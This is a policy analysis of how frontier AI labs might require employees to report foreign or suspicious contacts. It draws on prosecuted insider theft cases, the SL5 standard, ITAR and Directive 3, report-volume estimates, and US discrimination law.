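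Prosecutors had charged another Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, with obtaining users' private information for Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 announcement, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He had left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, after Twitter confronted him about his use of its systems, so the 2022 trial concerned Abouammo alone. If the charges are true, one government had recruited two people at the same company at about the same time. A report from a colleague who had refused an approach would then be especially valuable.

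### New employers at Apple and a buyer at L3Harris

Two engineers on Apple's self-driving car project resigned in the spring of 2018, and both were joining Chinese car technology companies or their subsidiaries. Prosecutors say one of them, Weibao Wang, signed an acceptance letter with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company in November 2017 and waited more than four months before telling Apple he was leaving. Apple checked his access records only after his last day, and found that he had viewed a great deal of confidential material shortly before leaving. When agents searched his home that June, he told them he had no travel plans, then flew to China the same night. The Justice Department made the charges against him public in 2023, and they remain allegations.

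When Xiaolang Zhang resigned from Apple, he told his manager that he was moving to China and planned to work for XPeng, an electric car maker. The manager thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who reviewed his records. Federal agents arrested Zhang at San Jose airport in July 2018 before he could board a flight to China, and in 2022 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

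Zhang disclosed nothing about the theft, but naming his new employer was enough to prompt Apple to investigate while he was still in the country. The two cases illustrate how a disclosure can help a company even when the employee leaves out the most important information. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though, and Zhang spoke up only because he was resigning anyway.

Wang's alleged job would have been a difficult case for either kind of rule. An ordinary conflict-of-interest policy covers an employee's current work, and he had not started the job yet. A rule triggered by nationality would apply only if the American subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as foreign. A lab could avoid both problems by requiring staff to report every job they accept elsewhere, but many would see that as a way to make leaving harder.

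The last case comes from a company that already worked within the clearance system. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). He had sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Cleared employees at defense contractors must report foreign contacts under the government rules described earlier. Whatever duties applied to Williams personally, a Russian buyer of hacking tools is a very clear example of a reportable contact.

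### What a report could have added

The countries differed, but each concealed tie involved a personal gain offered by someone outside the company. Rongshu offered Ding a salary and stock, a Saudi official gave Abouammo a watch and cash, and Wang allegedly had a signed job letter. A rule requiring employees to report offers, payments and outside positions would cover nearly all of these ties without asking anyone to list relatives and friends abroad. It would also cover a bribe from an American competitor.

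Immigration status is a much weaker guide. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before the first upload in the indictment, and Alfozan had been one since 2020. US export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a reporting rule limited to foreign persons would have exempted both men during the conduct prosecutors describe.

These cases were all prosecuted, so they are a selected sample. An engineer who refuses an offer and reports it to security does not become a defendant, so court records provide almost no evidence of how often reporting works. They also leave out anyone who was never caught. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that such theft is hard to catch without constantly watching employees. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said in the same article that some smaller AI companies he had advised had not thought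 about the problem at all.

Companies also handle many breaches internally. CNA reported that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. The report mentions no criminal charge. The three argued that the abrupt dismissals could discourage people from raising safety concerns. A sample that included dismissals like these would contain fewer hidden foreign employers and more disputes about what counts as confidential.

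Prosecutors' choice of charges also introduces bias. A secret job in Beijing or a payment from a Saudi official helps them prove intent, so they have good reason to bring cases that involve one. Someone who took the same files and kept them on a laptop might face only a lawsuit, or nothing. The share of defendants with hidden foreign ties therefore doesn't tell us how common such ties are among insiders.

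The table compares each tie with the two kinds of rule. The last column lists what would have stayed hidden if the employee had truthfully reported only the tie. The entries for Alfozan and Wang are based on allegations.

| Tie | Would a contact-reporting duty have covered it? | Did an ordinary conflict-of-interest or gift rule cover it? | What a report of the tie would not have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
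| Ding's job offer from Rongshu | Yes under a nationality trigger; under a conduct trigger only if job offers count | Not the offer, but Google barred him from taking the job | Uploads that had started about three weeks before the emails |
| Ding's own company, Zhisuan | Yes under a nationality trigger | Yes, Google's agreement barred it | His promise to investors that he could copy Google's technology |
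| Alfozan's messages with the Saudi royal | Yes under a nationality trigger; under a conduct trigger only if the invitation counts | Probably not, until he took a post | The alleged recordings |
| Alfozan's role at RAED Ventures | Yes under a nationality trigger | Such rules usually cover outside roles, but OpenAI's is not public | The alleged recordings |
| Abouammo's watch and payments | Yes under either trigger | Yes, Twitter's rules required him to disclose them | His searches of users' private data |
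| Wang's accepted job | Only if the US subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as foreign | Probably not before he started work | The alleged theft of Apple's files |
| Williams's Russian buyer | Yes under either trigger | Almost certainly | The theft of the tools he sold |

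## Deciding who must report and which contacts count

A lab that wants to know about ties like Ding's and Abouammo's has to choose which employees must report and which contacts count, because it can't ask every employee about every outsider they meet. Each choice affects the other. A lab could ask fifty people who can copy model weights to report every foreign friend, but asking thousands of staff to do the same would overwhelm the security team with paperwork. If the rule covers only bribes, threats and requests for secrets, few people will have anything to report in a given month, so the lab can apply it widely.

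### Everyone, or only people with access

A rule for all staff is easy to announce, and nobody has to ask whether it applies to them. It also covers people whom a rule for engineers alone would miss, such as a partnerships manager like Abouammo or an assistant who knows which foreign officials an executive is about to meet.

But most people at a large company know little that a foreign state would pay for, and reviewing their reports leaves the few security officers less time for reports from people who know more. A lab will also find it harder to explain why it needs to know about a payroll clerk's friends abroad than about those of an engineer who can download a model.

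For model weights, the lab can draw up its list of covered roles from its own systems. It would start with every account that can read the weight files, then add the administrators who could grant themselves that permission and the technicians who can physically reach the machines. The lab may find people who no longer need access, and removing them would shorten the list and make the weights safer. A lab may need to count these people anyway, since *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends that developers give regulators the number of employees at each level of access. The paper would put these counts in a confidential annex, because details of a company's defenses could help a malicious insider. The list of covered roles needs similar protection, since a foreign service could use it to choose whom to approach.

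It is much harder to use permissions to list the people with access to algorithmic secrets. Besides the shared code repository that many OpenAI staff could read, the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. At a company with code that open, a list based on permissions could include most of the engineers.

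Using access permissions to decide who must report can also leave people out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, points out that a training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories all at once. Some valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study also warns that an internal AI coding assistant that can search the whole codebase might show employees material from projects they have no permission to open.

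It may work better to start from the secrets. Research leads could name the few dozen unpublished methods that a competitor would most want and list who developed, reviewed or uses each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe properties that would help the leads choose these methods. A trick that takes two sentences to explain is easier to give away in conversation than a system of tens of thousands of lines of code, and some advantages last only weeks while others may last for years. Contact reporting is most useful for secrets that are quick to explain and stay valuable for a long time.

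The list will need regular updates, but it shouldn't drop people the moment they change teams, because they will still remember the methods after losing access to the project. Covered status could continue for a year or so after someone leaves a sensitive project. It can't easily continue after they leave the company, although the RAND experts thought that even amateur adversaries could exploit former employees.

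Compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it, is the RAND study's main principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. A lab with one big code repository would benefit from dividing it before writing a contact rule. Otherwise the rule must either cover nearly every engineer or leave out many who know the secrets.

### Tiers in the SL5 standard and in technology control plans

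The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants frontier labs to have the option of defending themselves against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. In its draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assign every position in a company to one of five sensitivity levels:

- Levels 1 and 2 start from ordinary corporate access. Employees sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors its systems.
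- Level 3 adds foreign contact reporting and restrictions on second jobs.
- Level 4 adds notice of travel and an acknowledgment that critical operations need two people's authorization.
- Level 5 is for custodians of the weights, who follow special protocols and accept restrictions after they leave.

The standard proposes a contact-reporting duty that starts at Level 3, the middle of the scale. Below that, a company would still collect a good deal of information, because employees at all levels would fill in a background form modeled on the government's questionnaire for clearance applicants. Employees would also sign their access agreements again at least once a year, which is a convenient time to remind them what they must report.

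The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, but says that the people listed don't necessarily endorse it. It assumes a very strong opponent, comparable to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. A lab with more modest aims can still use the levels, but it should state that knowing a major algorithmic secret puts someone in a covered role. Thiergart and colleagues include AI research among the assets to protect, but they describe the levels in terms of access to models and to infrastructure that is critical for security, so a scientist who has never handled weights might end up at a low level despite knowing the company's best training method.

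A technology control plan sorts people for a different reason, which is to stop controlled technology from reaching foreign persons without a license. According to Khawam and Schnabel, the Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. They suggest three levels of screening for AI labs. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with cyberattacks or weapons, would have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny.

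These steps are for vetting, but a reporting duty could follow them too. They also cover employees who can query an unreleased model, whom a list of file permissions would miss. Such a model can produce controlled information on request, so Khawam and Schnabel want labs to log employees' prompts and the model's outputs. An employee who can query the model freely may learn more than one who can open a few restricted folders.

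However, a lab shouldn't copy the way a control plan divides staff by legal status, which would have grouped Ding and Alfozan, both permanent residents, with citizens. For contact reporting, the lab can keep the plan's steps and apply them to everyone with the same access.

### Two official tests for a contact

The test in Directive 3, the clearance system's reporting rule, is a "continuing association" that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. People often describe it as "close and continuing" contact, and ODNI itself uses those words about roommates in an answer to employees' questions, but the directive's test doesn't include the word "close". The test applies however the two people keep in touch, so a friend from an online game can count just as much as a neighbor.

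The duty to report any exchange of personal information applies even if the two people never speak again. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) describes this requirement as new in 2017. The directive doesn't define "personal information", which could mean a medical history or a phone number. It exempts casual public contact only where no other part of the directive requires a report. On a strict reading, a clearance holder who swaps phone numbers with a Canadian at a party must report the contact.

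These rules apply to unofficial contact. ODNI lets each agency set its own rules for contact in the course of work, so a lab that copied the directive would have to do the same. Work contacts probably make up most of a researcher's dealings with foreigners.

The other test comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military technology. Section 126.18, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, tells foreign companies when they may share American defense technology with employees who hold another country's nationality. One way to qualify is to screen those employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China. The section lists what counts:

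- regular travel to such a country, or keeping a residence there
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from it
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- continued, demonstrated allegiance to it
- other acts that suggest the employee might pass the technology on

Nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from access, but an employee who has substantive contacts with people from certain restricted countries counts as a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the department on request. A US lab isn't bound by this section and could use it only as a model.

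The test replaced a cruder one that, until 2011, effectively required foreign companies to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. The State Department dropped that requirement because of the paperwork and because it conflicted with other countries' human rights, privacy and labor laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011). The newer test is based on whom employees deal with instead of where they were born. It still depends largely on nationality, because most items on the list count only when they involve a restricted country.

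### The tests applied to one researcher

A hypothetical researcher at a US lab is an American citizen who grew up in Guangzhou, where her parents, both Chinese citizens, still live. She writes papers with a colleague in Zurich and another in Beijing, and talks to dozens of strangers at two conferences a year. Recruiters write to her most weeks. She also maintains an open-source library with people she knows only by username.

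| Contact | Directive 3 | ITAR section 126.18 | A conduct trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | Depends on the employer's rule for work contacts; yes once a friendship develops | Yes for Beijing, no for Zurich | Only if one of them asks about the lab's unpublished work |
| Conference conversations | No for casual talk; arguably yes if she swaps personal details with a foreigner | Yes if the other person is a national of a restricted country | Only if someone presses her for secrets or offers her something for them |
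| Parents in Guangzhou | Yes, once, then again if the relationship changes significantly | Yes | Only if someone uses them to put pressure on her |
| Recruiter messages | Usually no, but perhaps yes if she sends a foreign recruiter her résumé | Yes if the recruiter is from a restricted country or acts for one | Only if the recruiter wants inside information |
| Open-source collaborators | No, unless she knows that one is foreign and they become friends | Yes for any she learns is a national of a restricted country | Only if one asks for secrets or access |

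The ITAR test has no exemption for casual contact, which matters a great deal in AI research. Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding that 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Not all of them are Chinese nationals, but a researcher who spent an hour at a poster session would almost certainly make a "recent contact". Read literally, the test would also cover a Chinese colleague at the next desk. A foreign arms manufacturer screening a handful of employees can use its judgment about such contacts, but lab staff who face discipline for omitting one would find it hard to know which to report.

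The country list also creates gaps. A list of countries to which the United States won't sell weapons is unlikely to include Saudi Arabia, a major customer, so contacts with the Saudi officials in the Twitter case probably wouldn't have counted. Directive 3 avoids this gap by treating all foreign countries alike, but it therefore also covers contacts in allied countries, such as a cousin in Toronto.

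Neither test works well for the open-source library. The researcher can't report a volunteer's nationality when she knows only a username, and a rule that required her to find out would make her question volunteers about their citizenship.

### Nationality or conduct

The best argument for a nationality trigger is that a skilled recruiter may ask for nothing improper for a long time. By the time the playground spy in OpenAI's training sessions asks about work, the parent may take the questions for a friend's curiosity. A nationality trigger makes the friendship reportable early on, provided the spy admits to being foreign. A conduct trigger depends on the parent noticing that the friend's behavior has changed, and people don't report an approach they took for small talk. In the RAND study, experts were most concerned about intelligence gathering through people, including employees who unintentionally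 give away secrets in casual conversation.

A nationality trigger can also be easier to follow than one based on suspicion, because two honest employees can disagree about whether a question was suspicious. Some intelligence agencies ask staff to list even passive social media connections with foreigners, which ClearanceJobs calls "arguably overkill but at least a clear requirement".

That clarity disappears when employees don't know who is foreign, as with the library's contributors. A nationality trigger also misses an American middleman working for a foreign intelligence service. Most of what it collects describes ordinary life, such as having parents in Guangzhou, rather than anything a person has done. Some forms of it may also violate discrimination law.

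Requiring reports based on a contact's conduct gives a security officer information to act on. If a stranger has offered $5,000 for an hour's talk about training methods, the officer can warn colleagues who may hear from the same person and ask who else already has. Employees also have less reason to withhold such a report, because it concerns the stranger's behavior and doesn't reflect badly on them.

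For most labs, a conduct trigger, which bases reporting on what the contact does, is the better rule. Its main weakness is that employees may not recognize suspicious conduct, but training can partly make up for this. An employee who has heard that a paid "expert interview" is a common first approach will recognize one sooner. The lab can also write the rule in terms of plain facts, such as an offer of money or a request for secrecy, so that employees don't have to judge whether a new friend is a spy.

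### A sample definition

A short rule along these lines might read:

> An employee in a covered role must tell the security team within three working days if anyone outside the company, of any nationality, (1) asks for unpublished information about the company's models, methods, security or staff, or for access to its systems or buildings, without a business reason that the company has approved; (2) offers or gives the employee money, travel, paid consulting or a gift worth more than $100 in connection with their work here; (3) threatens or pressures the employee, or someone close to them, in connection with their work here; or (4) asks the employee to hide a contact from the company or to break a company rule. The employee must also report any outside position or advisory work in AI before starting it. The employee does not have to report family ties, friendships, joint papers, conference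 conversations, open-source work or ordinary job offers in themselves.

The deadline and the $100 limit are placeholders. The finished text would also need exceptions for regulators and journalists, since the first item as drafted would cover a phone call from a journalist.

This wording fits Abouammo's case best of the past cases, because the watch clearly falls under the second item. It fits Ding's less well because it leaves out ordinary job offers like Rongshu's, so he would have had nothing to report until he began acting for the company about half a year later.

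The draft would not cover Wang's and Alfozan's alleged agreements to take other jobs, because neither man had started the new work. A lab could also require employees to report any job they have agreed to take, but some people would delay signing until they were ready to resign.

The lab could also require employees to report continuing private contact with officials of a foreign government. This rule would have covered Alfozan's alleged messages with a Saudi minister, and few people in covered roles are likely to have such contacts. It would bring back a small nationality trigger, so the lawyers would have to review it separately. The lab would also need to define "official" narrowly enough to exclude an aunt who teaches at a state school. Even so, the rule would probably burden employees less than a duty to announce every job they accept.

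### How many reports each rule would produce

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 400 of them in covered roles. Each covered employee would have 40 contacts to report a year under a broad nationality trigger and two under a conduct trigger. Each report takes a combined 20 minutes for the employee to write and a security officer to read. The nationality trigger would therefore produce 16,000 reports a year, which would take about 5,300 hours.

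| Rule at the invented lab | People | Reports per person | Reports a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality trigger, covered roles | 400 | 40 | 16,000 | about 5,300 |
| Nationality trigger, all staff | 4,000 | 40 | 160,000 | about 53,000 |
| Conduct trigger, covered roles | 400 | 2 | 800 | about 270 |
| Conduct trigger, all staff | 4,000 | 2 | 8,000 | about 2,700 |

If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the nationality trigger would take about three full-time employees' time for the 400 covered roles and about 30 employees' time for all staff. The conduct trigger would take less than seven weeks of one employee's time for the covered roles. Applying it to all staff would take half as much time as applying the nationality trigger to the covered roles.

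All the inputs here are assumptions, including the size of the lab. Forty contacts per person a year might be a reasonable estimate for a rule that counts each new foreign acquaintance. A rule that kept Directive 3's exemption for casual contact, and required updates only after a significant change, would produce fewer. At ten reports per person, employees in the covered roles would file 4,000 reports a year and spend about 1,300 hours on them.

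The figure of two is even less certain, because the labs haven't published how often outsiders make suspicious approaches to their staff. It also depends on a carefully drafted rule. If the rule covered every recruiter's message and each of the 400 people received one a week, they would file 20,800 reports a year, more than under the nationality trigger.

The number of covered roles matters just as much. If half the invented lab's staff could read most of its code and the lab covered them all, the nationality trigger would produce 80,000 reports, which would take about 26,700 hours. The estimate of 20 minutes per report excludes follow-up, such as an interview or a check of access logs, which could take days for a single serious report.

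A lab can replace these guesses with its own numbers fairly easily. Before the rule begins, it could ask 20 volunteers from covered roles to count for a month the contacts that each definition would make reportable, without recording names. The count will be higher in a month with a big conference, so it would help to count in one month with a conference and one without.

### Signs that the scope is wrong

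A pile of unread reports is the clearest sign that a reporting rule is too broad. Directive 3 requires agencies to analyze and act on what people report, and ODNI must monitor whether the requirements work and recommend changes. A lab can do something similar by recording how long each report waits to be read. If a report of a bribe waits three weeks behind accounts of conference dinners, the lab needs to narrow its definition of a reportable contact. The lab should also review each category once a year and drop any that has never led to a warning, a question or a change in access.

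Mass non-compliance is harder to see because missing reports leave no trace, but the lab can compare the reports it receives with facts it already has. If the rule covers foreign co-authors and the lab's researchers published papers with 200 of them last year, 15 reports mean that most people are ignoring the rule. A widely ignored rule is worse than a narrower one that people follow, because almost anyone could be in breach and managers could choose whom to punish.

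If the rule is vague, some employees will report everything. Identical one-line reports or frequent questions about what counts suggest that employees can't tell what the lab wants reported. A few worked examples may be enough. If people still ask about the same kind of contact after reading them, the lab should rewrite that part of the definition.

A low number of reports is harder to interpret. If 400 people under a conduct trigger file three reports in a year, outsiders may be making few approaches, or employees may not recognize the approaches or may be afraid to report them. The security team could use an anonymous survey to ask employees whether they had any approaches they didn't report, and why they didn't report them.

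A lab can define reportable contacts well and still have the wrong list of covered roles. If executive assistants, office managers or recruiters who have no duty to report keep telling the security team about strangers asking questions, those strangers have a different idea than the lab does of who is useful. The lab should then add those jobs to the list, even if they involve no coding.

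## Checking the rule against discrimination law

US law lets a company ask its staff about their outside contacts. The company risks violating discrimination law if it asks only some of them, chosen by origin, or if a rule for everyone burdens one group much more than the rest. A lab in California has four laws to check, since a rule that complies with one can still violate another. They are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, section 1981 (a statute from just after the Civil War), section 1324b (a provision of immigration law), and the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

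### National origin and citizenship under Title VII

Title VII, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers hiring, firing and the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". A duty to report contacts or face discipline is such a condition, so an employee could challenge it without waiting to be fired. She would need to show only "some harm" to a term or condition of her job, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024).

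The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished citizenship from national origin in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, was rejected for a job as a seamstress because the company did not hire noncitizens. The justices ruled 8 to 1 for the company, holding that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which her ancestors came. They reasoned that Congress could hardly have meant to ban citizenship requirements when the federal government imposed them on its own employees. It also helped the company that people of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96 percent of its San Antonio staff.

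This ruling gives a lab less freedom than it seems to. The justices added that Title VII prohibits a citizenship rule whenever it has the "purpose or effect" of discriminating by national origin. Their example was an employer that hires noncitizens of Anglo-Saxon background but refuses those of Mexican or Spanish ancestry. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has the same test in its regulations, as reproduced by J. J. Keller (2022). A lab that treated Chinese citizens differently from French ones would be much closer to the justices' example of illegal conduct than the clothing company was, because the company distinguished only between Americans and everyone else.

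### Section 1981 and California law

Section 1981 gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens". In Espinoza's case, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the statute protects aliens as such, because her lawyers had not raised the point in the lower courts. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Court held that the statute's protection against racial discrimination extends to ancestry and ethnic characteristics. A Chinese American engineer could therefore sue under it if her lab singled her out for her ancestry.

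Appeals courts have disagreed about whether section 1981 covers private discrimination against noncitizens. The Fifth Circuit held in 1987 that it does not, and the Second Circuit held in 1998 that it does. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, decided in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024) that the statute protects US citizens from hiring discrimination based on their citizenship. The plaintiff said that Meta preferred visa holders. A California lab should expect the same court to protect noncitizens too. Section 1981 requires proof of intent, but unlike Title VII it does not cap damages.

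California's Fair Employment and Housing Act bans discrimination by race, ancestry, national origin and other grounds, including in working conditions. State regulations define national origin to include marriage to, or association with, people of a particular national origin. A contact-reporting rule about an employee's Chinese friends is a rule about association. The act makes an exception for security regulations of the United States or the State of California, but not for a company's own security policy.

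### The immigration statute and the export-rule settlements

Section 1324b of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, covers citizenship directly, but over a narrower range of decisions. It bans discrimination in hiring, in recruitment or referral for a fee, and in discharge, but does not mention terms and conditions of employment. On a plain reading, a lab that made only its noncitizen staff file reports would not break this statute until it dismissed or refused to hire someone because of the rule.

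The difference from Title VII's wording looks deliberate. An employee's lawyer could still argue for a wider reading, because a judge who finds a violation may order the employer to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments, shifts or movements. But a list of remedies is weak grounds for expanding the list of violations.

The ban on citizenship discrimination protects US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and asylees. It leaves out people on work visas, as well as permanent residents who don't apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible. A Chinese researcher on a work visa would have to rely on the other three laws.

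Several employers have broken section 1324b by misreading export rules, usually the ITAR rules on military technology. They mistook limits on who may see controlled technology for limits on whom they may employ. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the export regulations contain no hiring requirements.

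The law firm Clifford Chance made this mistake in 2017 when it staffed 36 document-review positions. According to the Justice Department, the firm excluded noncitizens and Americans with a second nationality, and removed three people who were already working. The firm argued that it had acted in good faith, but the department replied that the law has no good-faith exception, as Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under* (2019) recounts. The firm paid a $132,000 penalty in 2018. Honda Aircraft settled with the department for $44,626 in 2019 over at least 25 job postings that required a particular citizenship status.

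The 2023 General Motors settlement is the closest comparison to a reporting rule, because it involved people the company had already hired. As part of its export checks, GM made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, which the regulations did not require. GM paid $365,000, according to the Justice Department. A lab that made noncitizen recruits list their foreign contacts before starting work would be imposing a similar extra requirement.

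The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that for more than three years the company had discouraged asylees and refugees from applying and refused to consider them, while claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and fought the case instead of settling. A federal court froze the case that November while it considered a challenge to the department's administrative authority, according to Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025). Under the Trump administration, the department asked to drop the case. An administrative judge dismissed it on February 24, 2025, barring the government from bringing the same claims again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

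No judge ruled on whether SpaceX's alleged practice was legal, so other companies can't cite the outcome as permission. The Justice Department has also kept correcting the same error elsewhere. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes a case closed in March 2026, in which a manufacturing and distribution company promised to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person under export law. The current administration has focused more on employers that prefer visa holders to Americans. The department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement* reports eight settlements since the department relaunched its campaign against that practice in 2025.

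A lab with a technology control plan will already have a list of foreign persons on its staff, which it compiled to decide who needs an export license. Using that list to decide who must report contacts would impose a duty that no license requires and repeat the mistake in these settlements.

### The national security exception

Title VII's national security exception would not cover a reporting rule that a lab's management adopts on its own, however serious the threat. The exception lets an employer reject an applicant or dismiss an employee who has not met a security requirement attached to the job, but the requirement must come from a security program under a federal statute or an executive order.

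Members of the lab's cleared team, by contrast, report under Directive 3, which belongs to a government program, so the lab could probably rely on the exception if it had to remove one of them from classified work for refusing to report. Even then, the exception's wording covers refusals to hire and dismissals but does not mention imposing heavier duties on some of the people who stay.

Government help with vetting doesn't fill the gap by itself. According to Khawam and Schnabel, the June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. Since a company can decline such a partnership, it is hard to describe it as a requirement. An export license might do more. Khawam and Schnabel note that the government can attach safeguards to a license for an individual foreign employee. If contact reporting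 were one of those safeguards, the lab would be following a government order for that person, and section 1324b exempts citizenship distinctions that the law requires. It is less clear that a license condition counts as a "security program" under Title VII.

Title VII also allows an employer to require a particular national origin where it is a genuine qualification for the job and "reasonably necessary" to the normal running of the business. Courts read this exception narrowly. It is a poor fit for a reporting rule, because a lab that employs Chinese nationals and asks them for reports has already accepted that they can do the job.

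### Neutral rules that burden one group more

All these exceptions concern disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Title VII also covers disparate impact, where a rule that applies to everyone burdens one group more than others. Employees must first show this effect, usually with statistics. The employer can then defend the rule as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the employees can still win by pointing to an alternative with less effect that the employer refused to adopt. Under the U.S. Code, business necessity is not a defense to intentional discrimination.

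The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to end investigations of such charges, according to National Law Review. The EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan gives priority to intentional discrimination, as Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* describes. The same month, the Justice Department issued an opinion that key parts of the EEOC's approach to disparate impact were unconstitutional. Mondaq's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance, Marking Further Shift Toward Neutral Employment Decision-Making* notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII.

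Employees can still sue. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* expects the EEOC to keep issuing right-to-sue letters in response to these charges, which allow the employee to go to court without the agency. A lab should also plan for EEOC policy to change, because its rule may well outlast the administration. The EEOC can still take an interest in a neutral rule if it looks like a cover for intentional discrimination. When the commission withdrew its guidance on criminal records in October 2026, its chair, Andrea Lucas, said that Title VII still prohibits "employment requirements that are proxies for intentional discrimination".

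### Three versions of the rule

The table applies the four laws to three rules a lab might consider. The entries are estimates because no court appears to have ruled on a contact-reporting duty at a private AI company.

| Rule | Title VII | Section 1981 | Section 1324b | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese nationals report their contacts | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful in California | Unlawful if the lab rejects or dismisses a protected person because of it | Probably unlawful |
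| Everyone reports contacts with Chinese nationals | Open to a disparate-impact claim, and to a claim of intent if the lab was aiming at Chinese American staff | A risk only if employees can prove intent | Little bearing | Open to both claims, and to one based on association |
| Everyone in a covered role reports suspicious approaches | Low risk if enforced evenly | Low risk if enforced evenly | Low risk if enforced evenly | Low risk if enforced evenly |

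Espinoza's case would be a weak defense for a lab that required reports only from Chinese nationals, because the clothing company in that case treated all noncitizens alike. The lab would argue that its rule depends on citizenship and exempts its many Chinese American employees, just as the company employed many Mexican Americans. But the justices remarked that nobody had accused the company of rejecting Mexicans while hiring other foreigners, and the lab would be assigning its reporting duty in roughly that way. Nearly all Chinese citizens are also of Chinese national origin, so a court would have little trouble finding that the rule has the effect of discriminating by national origin.

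A rule requiring everyone to report contacts with Chinese nationals would apply to all staff but could burden some much more than others. An engineer from Ohio might file one report a year, while a colleague with parents in Guangzhou could have something to report every week. The lab would have to show that it needed all those reports, and employees could propose the narrower rule on suspicious approaches as a less burdensome alternative.

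The lab's own documents could further weaken its legal position. If its security chief wrote a memo that cited Harris and Harris on the targeting of ethnic Chinese and recommended this trigger as a way to monitor those employees, the memo would be evidence of intent, and business necessity would no longer be a defense. A rule that also covered conversations with Chinese colleagues would invite harassment complaints. Extending the trigger to all foreign nationals would make it harder to argue that the lab was targeting one national origin, but the extra work would still fall mostly on immigrants and their children.

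A rule on suspicious approaches has the best chance in court because the duty to report doesn't depend on the origin of the employee or the contact. Employees of Chinese origin might still file more reports if foreign services approach them more often. But the burden would be a few short reports a year, and a lab can easily explain why it wants to know that someone offered an engineer money for its training methods. The remaining danger is that people discriminate when they apply the rule. Managers might add Chinese-born staff to the list of covered roles on a hunch, or security officers might treat an ordinary question as suspicious because the person asking it had a Chinese name.

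The optional clause on private contact with foreign officials falls between these rules. It applies to all employees in covered roles and to all foreign governments, and whether a contact must be reported depends on the contact's job. Immigrants are more likely to have a relative in a foreign ministry, so the clause could have some disparate impact. It is probably defensible, though, because few employees would have anything to report and the lab has a good business reason to ask, since officials can act for a state.

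### The argument from family ties

People who worry most about espionage may find this legal analysis irrelevant. They argue, as does the letter published by Senator Jim Banks, that a state applies pressure where it has leverage, such as family or money in China. An engineer whose mother depends on a state hospital in Wuhan can be threatened in a way that a colleague with parents in Ohio cannot. On this view, a rule that ignores the difference spreads a small security team over thousands of people, most of whom Beijing cannot coerce.

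The mechanism is plausible, and employees don't all face the same risk. But the law doesn't accept a true generalization about a group as a reason to treat each member differently. The Supreme Court settled this for sex discrimination in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department had charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average, and it lost even though the average was correct. The same section of Title VII covers national origin.

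An employee's origin, like the senators' count of Chinese nationals, is a crude guide to leverage. Khawam and Schnabel would look at contacts, conduct and access instead. A lab can measure access for every employee, and an employee's access limits how much they could give away if coerced.

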